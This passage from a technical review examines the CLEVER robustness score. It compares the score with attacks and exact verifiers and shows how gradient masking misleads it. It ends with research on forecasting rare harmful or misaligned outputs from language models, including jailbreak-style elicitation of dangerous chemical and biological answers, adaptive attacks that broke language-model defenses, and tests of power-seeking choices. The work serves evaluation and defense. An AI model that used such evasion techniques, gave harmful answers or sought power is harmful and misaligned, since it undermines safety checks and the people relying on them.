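Weng and colleagues tested 11 image classifiers: four for MNIST digits, four for CIFAR-10 photographs and three for ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets each contained a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the seven-layer network. One defense, defensive distillation, trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network instead of plain labels. The other, bounded ReLU, caps each unit's output.

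They ran two attacks on every network, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly moves all pixels by a small fixed amount using only the sign of the gradient. Both attacks succeeded on every image. The iterative method is designed to keep the largest change to any one pixel small, so its Euclidean distances are usually poor upper bounds on the true minimum distance. On Inception-v3 with random target classes, its average distance was 2.26, compared with 0.60 for Carlini–Wagner.

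The table gives average Euclidean distances. In each cell the first number is the Carlini–Wagner distance and the second is the CLEVER score.

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 2.58 / 1.41 | 1.83 / 1.43 | 1.13 / 1.38 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 2.38 / 1.26 | 2.01 / 1.23 | 1.50 / 0.99 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 2.64 / 1.53 | 2.24 / 1.34 | 1.54 / 1.33 |
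| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.35 / 3.31 | 1.92 / 2.57 | 1.40 / 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 1.12 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 2.07 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.05 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.29 / 0.23 |
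| ResNet-50 | 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| MobileNet | 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.19 / 0.14 |

The average score is below the average attack distance in 28 of the 33 cells, as a lower bound should be. The exceptions are all three cells for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU and the runner-up cells for the two networks with one hidden layer. Both averages in a cell cover the same images, so in each of these five cells at least one image has a score larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, which means the score is not a lower bound for that image. The excess is largest in absolute terms for bounded ReLU with the least likely class, where the score averaged 3.312 and the attack distance 2.349.

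The CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer has the largest relative excess, a factor of 2.3. Its average score is about 0.6 for all three kinds of target, although the attack needed a change more than four times as large to reach the least likely class as to reach the runner-up.

Averages can hide errors on single images, so Weng and colleagues also counted, for the ImageNet networks, how many of 100 images had a Euclidean score above the Carlini–Wagner distance:

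| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

These percentages are minimum error rates, because a score below the attack distance can still be above the true distance, and a stronger attack could reveal more such errors. Weng and colleagues note that in the failing cases on Inception-v3, the score was only slightly above the attack distance, but even a small excess is an error for a supposed lower bound.

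When the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any pixel, no ImageNet score exceeded an attack distance. The scores were also much looser, averaging between about a tenth and a third of the smaller attack distance. Among the smaller networks, the average score exceeded the average attack distance only for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class, where the score averaged 0.014 and the iterative attack's distance averaged 0.013.

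CLEVER scores that were all wrong by the same factor would still show which of several networks is most robust. Weng and colleagues report that the scores are aligned with the attack distances, and for CIFAR-10 with random targets the two measures rank the four networks identically. For ImageNet with random targets the rankings are reversed. ResNet-50 has the largest attack distance and the smallest score, while Inception-v3 has the smallest attack distance and the largest score. The three attack distances differ by less than 10% and are only upper bounds, so the true order is unknown. On MNIST the network with bounded ReLU ranks third by attack distance and first by score.

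### Comparison with exact distances

If a CLEVER score is half the attack distance, the score may be too low or the attack may have missed a closer adversarial example, and the attack distance alone cannot show which. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, computed the minimum adversarial distortion for networks small enough to solve exactly. They used Reluplex, a solver that decides whether any adversarial example exists within a given radius, and repeatedly halved the range of possible radii.

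The same paper introduced two faster methods that prove lower bounds. Fast-Lin first works out a range [l, u] for the input to each ReLU. If the range includes zero, the unit may be on or off, and Fast-Lin encloses its output between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the output lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Carrying these linear bounds through all the layers gives a guaranteed minimum for the margin, and a search finds the largest radius at which this minimum stays positive. Fast-Lip resembles CLEVER more closely, but it computes a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant instead of an estimate, by finding the worst on-off pattern for each component of the gradient separately.

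The test networks classified MNIST digits and had two or three layers of 20 units. The table shows averages over 100 images, with the size of a perturbation measured as the largest change to any one pixel.

| Layers and target class | Fast-Lin (proven) | CLEVER | Reluplex (exact) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, runner-up | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 2, random | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
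| 2, least likely | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 3, runner-up | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 3, random | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 3, least likely | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

CLEVER's averages are between 53% and 57% of the exact distance, and Fast-Lin's are between 29% and 46%. The attack overestimates the exact distance by only 4% to 19%, so on these networks it is a far better estimate than CLEVER. This also weakens the suggestion by Weng and colleagues, in the CLEVER paper, that a substantial gap between the score and the attack distance might mean a more effective attack exists. Here the attack distance was about twice the score, but even the best possible attack could have closed only a small part of that gap.

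These results are the best evidence that CLEVER can be a reasonable lower bound in practice. However, they are averages, so they do not show that the score was below the exact distance for each of the 100 images. The networks were also tiny. Even on the three-layer network, Reluplex took 4.7 to 12.6 hours per image, while Fast-Lin took about six milliseconds.

For larger networks, the proven bounds were too loose to check CLEVER. In tests with random targets on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer, Fast-Lin proved that the average distance was at least 0.0009, and the attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.0187. The true average could be anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of 21, so CLEVER's average of 0.0131 may be accurate or far off.

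### Comparison with exact slopes

The Lipschitz guarantee is loose, so a CLEVER score can stay below the true distance even when its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L is wrong. Testing the extreme-value step itself requires comparing that estimate with the exact value of L.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, made this comparison. Their method, LipMIP, writes the network's output calculation and the backpropagation of its gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem where some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether each ReLU is on or off. A solver then finds the largest gradient norm in the region. The running time can grow exponentially with network size, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

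They ran CLEVER with its usual 500 batches of 1,024 points and recorded the largest gradient norm among 1,000 random points for comparison. The table shows the average error of each estimate of L. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished 1s from 7s.

| Networks and region | Gradient norm | Largest of 1,000 samples | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel within 0.1 | 1-norm | −42% | −37% |
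| MNIST, each pixel within 0.1 | ∞-norm | −44% | −38% |
| MNIST, each pixel within 0.2 | ∞-norm | −35% | −27% |
| Random weights, 16 inputs, unit cube | ∞-norm | −30% | −13% |
| Trained on synthetic data, 10 inputs, unit cube | 1-norm | −33% | +28% |

For a sixth setting, synthetic data with the ∞-norm, the table lists an error of zero for CLEVER and 4% for the exact method. The running times suggest that the two rows are swapped, in which case CLEVER overestimated L by 4%.

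On the MNIST networks, CLEVER always underestimated the slope L, which makes a network look more robust than it is. The claimed safe radius is the margin divided by L, so an estimate of L that is 37% too low makes the radius 59% too large (1/0.63 ≈ 1.59). An overestimate of 28% makes the radius 22% too small.

CLEVER drew 512 times as many points as the simple baseline and then extrapolated beyond them. Together these steps reduced the underestimate on MNIST from 42% to 37%. CLEVER took 21 seconds per problem, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline and 69 seconds for the exact answer.

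CLEVER could have made similar errors on the Reluplex networks and still produced scores that looked safe. If it had underestimated L by 37% there too, the exact values of L would have given scores of about 35% of the true distance instead of 55%. The Lipschitz guarantee would then have been loose enough to keep the scores below the true distance despite the underestimate.

Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient deterministic algorithm can approximate L for every ReLU network to within a factor that grows slightly more slowly than the size of the network. Their theorem covers distances measured by the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. CLEVER is randomized, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it can still fail because all of its samples may miss the steepest region. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026)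 makes the more general point that nobody can estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant without sampling everywhere. The data do support a lower confidence bound, which approaches the true constant as sampling continues.

### What sound verification can reach

A verification method is sound if it never declares a network safe when an adversarial example exists. Such a method only has to determine whether any input in a given region violates a given property, so it can use any bounds tight enough for that case and does not need the exact Lipschitz constant. If it proves that no adversarial example lies within 0.01 of an image, then 0.01 is a true lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion.

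Specialists now compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest in which eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organizers used standard file formats and equal-cost hardware, and teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. The benchmarks cover a much wider range of problems than the 20-unit layers that Reluplex could handle in 2018.

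Verification is still NP-hard in the worst case, as Luo and colleagues point out, and Jordan and Dimakis doubted that accurate measurements were attainable for networks with millions of parameters. When a verifier can finish, its proof makes a CLEVER score unnecessary. CLEVER still has a practical advantage on networks that no verifier can handle, but the only way to check its scores there is to attack the network.

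### Four weak points in the statistics

The measurements above show that CLEVER's estimates can be too high or too low, but they don't show why. Several of its statistical assumptions are doubtful. Except where a source is named, the arguments here are deduced from the algorithm and standard statistics, and the published experiments did not test them.

The gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, which rules out an exact reverse Weibull limit. Weng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer. The effect on the estimate depends on the probability p that a random point lands in the steepest piece of the network. If p is 1 in 100,000, about five of the 500 batches will contain the true maximum L. A reverse Weibull fit must put its endpoint above the largest observation, so it will overestimate L. If p is 1 in a billion, all 512,000 samples will almost certainly miss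 the steepest piece, and the fit has to extrapolate to L. This could explain why Jordan and Dimakis found an overestimate with 10 inputs and underestimates with 784.

However, discreteness cannot explain every failure. The networks with one hidden layer in the 2018 experiments used softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU, so their gradients vary continuously. Their CLEVER scores for the runner-up class still exceeded the attack distances on average.

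**The samples are in the wrong place.** Nearly all of them lie close to the surface of the ball, far from the image but only a short distance along any particular direction. A point at distance 5 from a CIFAR-10 image is typically displaced only 5/√3072 ≈ 0.09 along the direction of an attack, while the Carlini–Wagner attack on the seven-layer network moved images 0.37 on average. A typical sample is therefore only a quarter of the way along the attack's path, and almost 5 units away from it in other directions.

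The published radius of 5 is even stranger when size means the largest change to any one pixel. Pixel intensities span a range of 1, but the algorithm as written draws each pixel from an interval of width 10. Unless the software clips the values to the valid range, almost none of the sampled points are images.

A smaller ball would help with both problems but would not make the estimate reliable. Jordan and Dimakis used MNIST regions that allowed changes of only 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel, and CLEVER still underestimated the slope by 27% to 38%.

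**The goodness-of-fit test rejects too rarely.** To support the reverse Weibull assumption, Weng and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. At a significance level of 0.05, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed, depending on the network, target and norm. The usual p-values are valid only if the curve was chosen without looking at the data. But they fitted all three parameters to the same 500 maxima they used in the test, which makes the gap smaller.

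With 500 observations and a normal curve fixed in advance, the test should reject at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 0.061. If the curve's mean and variance are estimated from the same data, the correct cutoff drops to about 0.040. Fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the data also lowers the cutoff, though by a different amount.

The pass rates suggest that the test was too lenient. A valid test at the 5% level rejects 5% of correct models, yet every fit passed for several networks. Even with only 200 images, the chance of that would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000.

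A fit could pass the test and still give a wrong score. For the MNIST network with bounded ReLU and the least likely class, the test rejected 6.7% of the Euclidean fits, and the average score was 0.96 above the average attack distance. Scores cannot exceed the cap of 5, so the rejected fits can account for at most 0.067 × 5 ≈ 0.34 of that excess. The rest must come from images whose fits passed. A curve can closely match the 500 observed maxima and still have its endpoint in the wrong place, because no observation lies near the endpoint.

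**The endpoint is hard to estimate by maximum likelihood.** Richard Smith showed in 1985 that how the estimate behaves depends on the exponent α, which equals −1/ξ. When α is above 2, the usual large-sample theory holds. Between 1 and 2, an estimate exists, but the usual standard errors are invalid. Below 1, the fitted density becomes infinite at the endpoint, so the likelihood grows without limit as the endpoint approaches the largest observation. The estimate that software returns then depends on where it starts and stops its search.

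Images are likely to have the opposite problem. Suppose the gradient norm has a smooth peak inside the ball and falls off with the square of the distance from it. The points where the norm is within t of its maximum then fill a region whose radius is proportional to √t and whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so α = d/2 and ξ = −2/d. For CIFAR-10, α is 1,536 and ξ is −0.00065, which is as close to zero as it is for the slopes between random pairs of points.

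The endpoint b − a/ξ is very sensitive to such small differences in ξ. It lies about 1,500a above b when ξ = −0.00065, but only 20a above b when ξ = −0.05. Also, few if any samples will come close enough to the peak for the data to show its shape.

### Where engineers still use such estimates

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes CLEVER as a metric, alongside attacks and defenses. An inaccurate score does limited harm if the toolbox's user treats it as one measurement among several. In robotics and control engineering, however, similar estimates support claims about safety.

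Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, plan the movements of a robot using a neural network that predicts how the robot will respond to commands. They need to know how wrong the network can be in situations it has not seen. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction error, b the largest distance from any point in a trusted region to the nearest training point, and e the largest error on the training points, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

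ε = L·b + e.

In the one-dimensional example, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, so the prediction is off by at most 0.186. The planner keeps the robot inside the trusted region and uses this bound to avoid obstacles.

To estimate L, Knuth and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes between random pairs of points, as Wood and Zhang did. Their algorithm takes more precautions than CLEVER. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the fit, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise it adds a margin proportional to the standard error of the fitted endpoint, so that the result should exceed L with a chosen probability ρ. The safety guarantee needs three constants estimated this way, and Knuth and colleagues give its probability as at least ρ³, or about 86% for ρ = 0.95.

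They state that this probability is valid only in the limit as the number of pairs in each batch goes to infinity. The added margin covers random variation in the fit, but not a wrong choice of distribution family or a steep region that the sampled pairs missed. The standard error also assumes that α is above 2.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a robot arm with seven joints. Including commands, the inputs have roughly a dozen dimensions instead of thousands. For a linear function with 14 inputs, the tail index of the slopes is −2/13 ≈ −0.15, which makes the endpoint far easier to find than in an image classifier.

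Some guarantees depend less visibly on the estimate. In *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025) use measurements to certify that a network of 10,000 connected oscillators is stable, meaning its trajectories converge whatever their starting points. They report a confidence level of 1 for this guarantee when the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is given. If an engineer estimates that constant with a reverse Weibull fit, the guarantee is only as reliable as the fit.

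*SCORE* (2026) addresses two of the weak points. It estimates a maximum to certify a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a system returns to equilibrium. It derives the reverse Weibull limit from a stated condition on how the function behaves near its peak, rather than assuming that any bounded quantity must have that limit. It also replaces uniform sampling with Langevin sampling, which combines random steps with a drift along the gradient, so it can concentrate points where the function is large. The fit would still miss a narrow peak that the sampler never visits.

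## Why does gradient masking make CLEVER report too much robustness?

Gradient masking is any property of a network that makes its gradients uninformative without making the network robust. It often makes attacks fail, because most attacks follow the gradient toward an adversarial example. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that masking also affects CLEVER, even though CLEVER runs no attack, and describes a fragile network for which every sampled gradient norm is zero.

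### The staircase

CLEVER's estimate of the slope depends only on gradient norms at random points. Let g be the margin of an undefended network that small changes can fool. Now put a staircase function in front of the network, which rounds each pixel up to the next of c equally spaced levels:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The margin becomes g(h(x)). With c = 255, the staircase returns an 8-bit image unchanged, because the image's pixel values are already among the staircase's levels. Any adversarial example saved as an 8-bit image therefore still works.

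Between jumps h is constant, so the gradient of g(h(x)) is zero. A random point lands exactly on a jump with probability zero, so all the block maxima are zero and the tail fit has no nonzero values to extrapolate from. A slope of zero would mean that the margin never falls, so CLEVER gives the fragile network its highest possible score, which is finite only because it is capped at R.

A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so a defender of CLEVER can object that the guarantee never covered it. Goodfellow answers by replacing each jump with a narrow linear ramp. The function is then Lipschitz continuous, with a very large constant, but random points will still miss ramps that are narrow enough.

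### How narrow the ramps must be

Goodfellow gives no figure for this, so the calculation here is an addition to the original argument. Let δ be the fraction of each step that the ramp takes up. CLEVER's samples typically move an MNIST pixel by about 5/√784 ≈ 0.18, or some 45 steps, so a pixel's position within its step is close to uniform. It lies on a ramp with probability δ. A sample with d pixels sees no gradient with probability (1 − δ)^d, and N samples all miss with probability

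(1 − δ)^(dN) ≈ e^(−δdN).

For d = 784 and N = 512,000, dN is about 4 × 10⁸, so δ must be well below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

| Ramp fraction δ | Chance that one sample misses | Chance that all 512,000 miss | Factor by which a ramp multiplies the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁷⁶ | practically 0 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 46% | practically 0 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.9998% | 37% | 400 million |
| 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.999998% | 99% | 40 billion |

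If even one sample lands on a ramp, CLEVER reports too little robustness instead of too much. The ramp climbs a whole step in a fraction δ of the step's width, so it multiplies the slope for that pixel by 1/δ. Suppose the margin is 2, the original slope for the pixel is 0.1 and δ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The sampled gradient norm is then at least 40 million, and since the fitted endpoint must lie above it, the score is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. If no sample lands on a ramp, the score is 5, so two runs on the same image could give very different scores.

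Goodfellow's illustration uses δ = 0.2, which makes the ramps visible but would not make CLEVER overestimate robustness on an MNIST image. About a fifth of the pixels in every sample would lie on ramps. If all pixels contribute similarly to the gradient, its Euclidean norm would rise by a factor of about √5, making the score too low. But at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, doubling the number of samples would almost certainly leave the score at its cap, so the usual convergence check would not reveal the problem.

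Such ramps are useful for answering the objection about continuity, but training is unlikely to produce them by accident. The plain staircase is the more realistic threat, because engineers put rounding steps in front of networks.

### Finite precision

Ramps this narrow also disappear in ordinary software. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, while a ramp with δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ is about 10⁻¹¹ wide. Most ramps in that range contain no 32-bit number, so the software computes a staircase even though the function is mathematically Lipschitz continuous.

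Goodfellow then generalizes this argument. A computer rounds every result to a finite number of bits, so any function it computes is either constant or changes in jumps. Strictly speaking, no network running on a computer satisfies CLEVER's continuity condition.

Taken literally, this premise proves little about the size of the error, because backpropagation multiplies formulas for the derivatives instead of measuring the jumps. The result is usually close to the gradient of the theoretical network.

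Saturation is a more practical problem. A sigmoid unit outputs σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and its slope is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). At u = 17 the true slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but evaluating this formula in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1 for σ(17), so the computed slope is 0. If enough units saturate, no gradient reaches the input. Goodfellow notes that Brendel and Bethge saw this interfere with attack-based tests in 2017.

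A robust network and a network whose gradients have vanished can both get a high CLEVER score, so the user can't tell them apart from the score alone.

Formal verification has a related problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers analyze the theoretical network, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results depend on the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the SoftSign activation, which never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes does in its 32-bit version. A proof about the theoretical network still rules out the narrow ramps that sampling misses.

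### The reply from CLEVER's developers

Weng and colleagues replied in October 2018, in the paper that introduced the second-order score. They handle the staircase with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had developed for attacks. BPDA runs the network forward as usual, including the rounding. On the backward pass, it replaces the rounding step with a differentiable approximation. Because h(x) is close to x, the simplest choice is the identity function, which gives

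∇[g(h(x))] ≈ ∇g, evaluated at h(x).

CLEVER then draws random points as before, rounds them, and records the gradient norm of the original network at the rounded points.

Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with two input transformations. One cut each color channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. They chose 100 images, skipped those the network misclassified, and used 200 batches of 1,024 points. The table gives average CLEVER scores for Euclidean distance.

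| Version of the network | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% under the transformations, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations add no intrinsic robustness. Athalye and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by using BPDA to circumvent both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. The experiment is less informative about the scores' accuracy because it has only one attack distance per target class, so it doesn't show whether each transformed network's scores lie below that network's own minimum adversarial distortion.

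The reply also makes three arguments without new experiments. CLEVER uses the raw class scores, known as logits, so saturation in the final conversion to probabilities cannot affect it. Its random points are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the image. It is also a white-box tool, meaning its user knows how the network works and can replace a step that causes problems.

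*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study of ballot scanners, supports the argument about logits. The researchers trained networks to classify ballot bubbles as filled or unfilled. For one image, a ResNet-20 gave the two classes logits of 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, these logits produced probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient of the usual training loss was exactly zero.

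On one dataset, a standard attack using that loss left the ResNet-20's accuracy at 100%, even when it could change every pixel by its full range. An attack using the difference between logits reduced the accuracy to 0%. CLEVER's margin is also a difference between logits, so it would have avoided this failure.

Using logits does not help when units inside the network saturate, though, and Goodfellow's example concerned sigmoid units in the network generally. The MNIST network with bounded ReLU had average CLEVER scores that exceeded the attack distances. It may be a milder case of the same problem, because a unit at its upper limit also has a slope of zero.

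The argument about random points works only if the masking is local. A staircase masks the gradient everywhere.

### What BPDA leaves open

The two sides nearly agree about known transformations. Goodfellow had already written that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew about the staircase and removed it, and BPDA is a practical way to do so. But the reply describes the concerns as safely eliminated, which is too strong even for known transformations.

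With BPDA, CLEVER samples slopes from the original network, but its score is meant to measure the robustness of the transformed one. Reducing a pixel from 8 bits to 3 maps level 31 to 0 and level 32 to 32, so a change of one level in the image can become a change of 32 levels in the network's input. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 becomes 0.125, which is larger than the average runner-up score of 0.102. Even with an exact Lipschitz constant for the original network, that score would not be a lower bound for the transformed network.

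An attacker can tolerate this kind of error much better than CLEVER can. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations because each step is slightly wrong. But the attacker can run the real network on the final image and see whether the prediction changes. CLEVER has no such check. An error in the gradient norms directly affects the estimated slope, and the result is still only an estimate of a bound.

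The user also has to know that something is masking the gradient. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers on these defenses all claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but none proved it. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the defenses relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which is masking that results from a defense's design. They circumvented six of those completely and the other partially.

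The repairs differed from case to case:

- Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros, so the identity function is no substitute for it. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth version of the encoding on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.
- Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. A gradient from one random draw was misleading, so they averaged over many draws.
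- PixelDefend used a generative model to clean the image in a long series of steps, through which gradients tended to vanish. BPDA reduced accuracy from the 46% its developers had reported to 9%.

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER only with bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, so their results don't show how it would perform on these three defenses. We also can't use the seven-out-of-nine figure to estimate how common masking is in ordinary networks, since all nine were defenses. The figure does show that specialists trying to measure robustness often missed or underestimated the problem.

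### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

When people test a network by attacking it, Athalye and colleagues say masking is likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. An attack with no limit on distortion should also always succeed, but it did not on the ballot networks. A CLEVER user could at least check for gradient norms of exactly zero, but this would miss gradients that are merely too small.

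Such checks are now common in papers on defenses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows the guidelines of Athalye and colleagues to test whether attacks grow stronger with more iterations and larger changes. *Keep It Real* (2025) used BPDA on image-compression defenses. The Hyperprior defense resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against BPDA. The CRDR defense kept most of its accuracy, although its gradients also became less useful for large changes.

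The standard tool is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over 10 percentage points. But a later attack, designed for cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri concludes that no single procedure handles masking in every setting.

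Removing gradient masking still takes separate work for each defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, call masking and obfuscation the most common reasons for incorrect robustness claims. They asked language-model agents to break 51 published implementations of defenses. The best agent on this set made 22 of them differentiable, but a one-step attack using the gradients succeeded on only 13 of those, so a gradient that looks usable can still point in a useless direction. In the final version of the paper, a combination of agents using models from 2025 broke 37% of the real-world defenses.

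Researchers have made the same mistake in other fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defenses against reconstructing training data looked effective partly because researchers tested them with fixed attacks that depended on altered gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

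CLEVER is still used alongside these attacks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) presents it as a measure of intrinsic vulnerability that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The score is still vulnerable to masking, because it depends on the same gradients. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) computes it from only 100 points per input, compared with 512,000 in the original experiments. For a 784-pixel image, 100 points would probably miss every ramp once δ was well below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so ramps about 5,000 times wider than before could go undetected.

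## How can a small test of a language model forecast its behavior over many more queries?

CLEVER needs a right endpoint, but a company about to release a language model often doesn't. If it has tested the model on 1,000 queries and expects a million in deployment, it needs to estimate how risky the riskiest of that million will be, which means estimating the one-in-a-million level. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Gumbel-tail method for doing this. Most of its authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

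The method uses m evaluation queries to forecast a model's behavior over n deployment queries, where n is much larger than m. It assumes that all the queries are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that deployment differs from the test only in size. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies break this assumption, as do ordinary users who find new uses for the model.

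### The elicitation probability

The elicitation probability p(x) of a query x is the probability that one sampled response to x shows the behavior of interest, such as giving instructions the model should refuse to give. A single response either shows the behavior or doesn't, but every query has an elicitation probability between 0 and 1, including queries that have never produced a failure.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 queries once, without a failure. The first model's riskiest query has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the second model's has one of one in a thousand. Their pass-or-fail records are identical, but the second model is far closer to failing. A tester who knows all 1,000 probabilities can also see how quickly queries become rarer as they become riskier. The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates this rate.

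Language models often seem to have a small but nonzero probability of responding harmfully to a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreaking tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the classifier that judged the responses. A classifier that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

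### What it costs to measure

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, another language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then measured elicitation probabilities in three ways, which require very different amounts of computation.

The approach that takes the least compute is to choose one sentence that contains the harmful information and calculate the probability that the model responds with exactly that sentence. The software runs the query and the sentence through the network once and multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. This needs no sampling, and it works even for a probability of 10⁻²⁰. However, it doesn't count the many other ways the model could word the same information. If a sentence has twelve tokens and the model gives each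 a probability of 30%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 5 in 10 million, even if the model is very likely to reveal the information in some form.

One can also measure the probability of a single informative keyword, given the query and the words before it in the fixed sentence. This also takes one pass and gives much larger values, but it applies to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's response, which not every attacker can do.

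Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring the real concern. Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses to each query and counted the fraction that contained the keyword anywhere. If fewer than ten queries for a substance produced the keyword at all, they drew 500 responses per query instead. With 10,000 queries, this required between one and five million responses per substance, and they did it for only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sampling can also miss rare failures. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 100 responses, and the method cannot use an estimate of zero because it takes logarithms.

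Most of their results are therefore based on fixed sentences and keywords. Angell and colleagues regard this as a limitation. They estimate the probability of any harmful response with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that, since the forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries, a tester could also reduce sampling by stopping early on any query that is clearly not among them.

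Some behaviors take little compute to measure exactly. To study misaligned actions, such as seeking power, Jones and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the letter of the misaligned option. The samples in this test were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular job.

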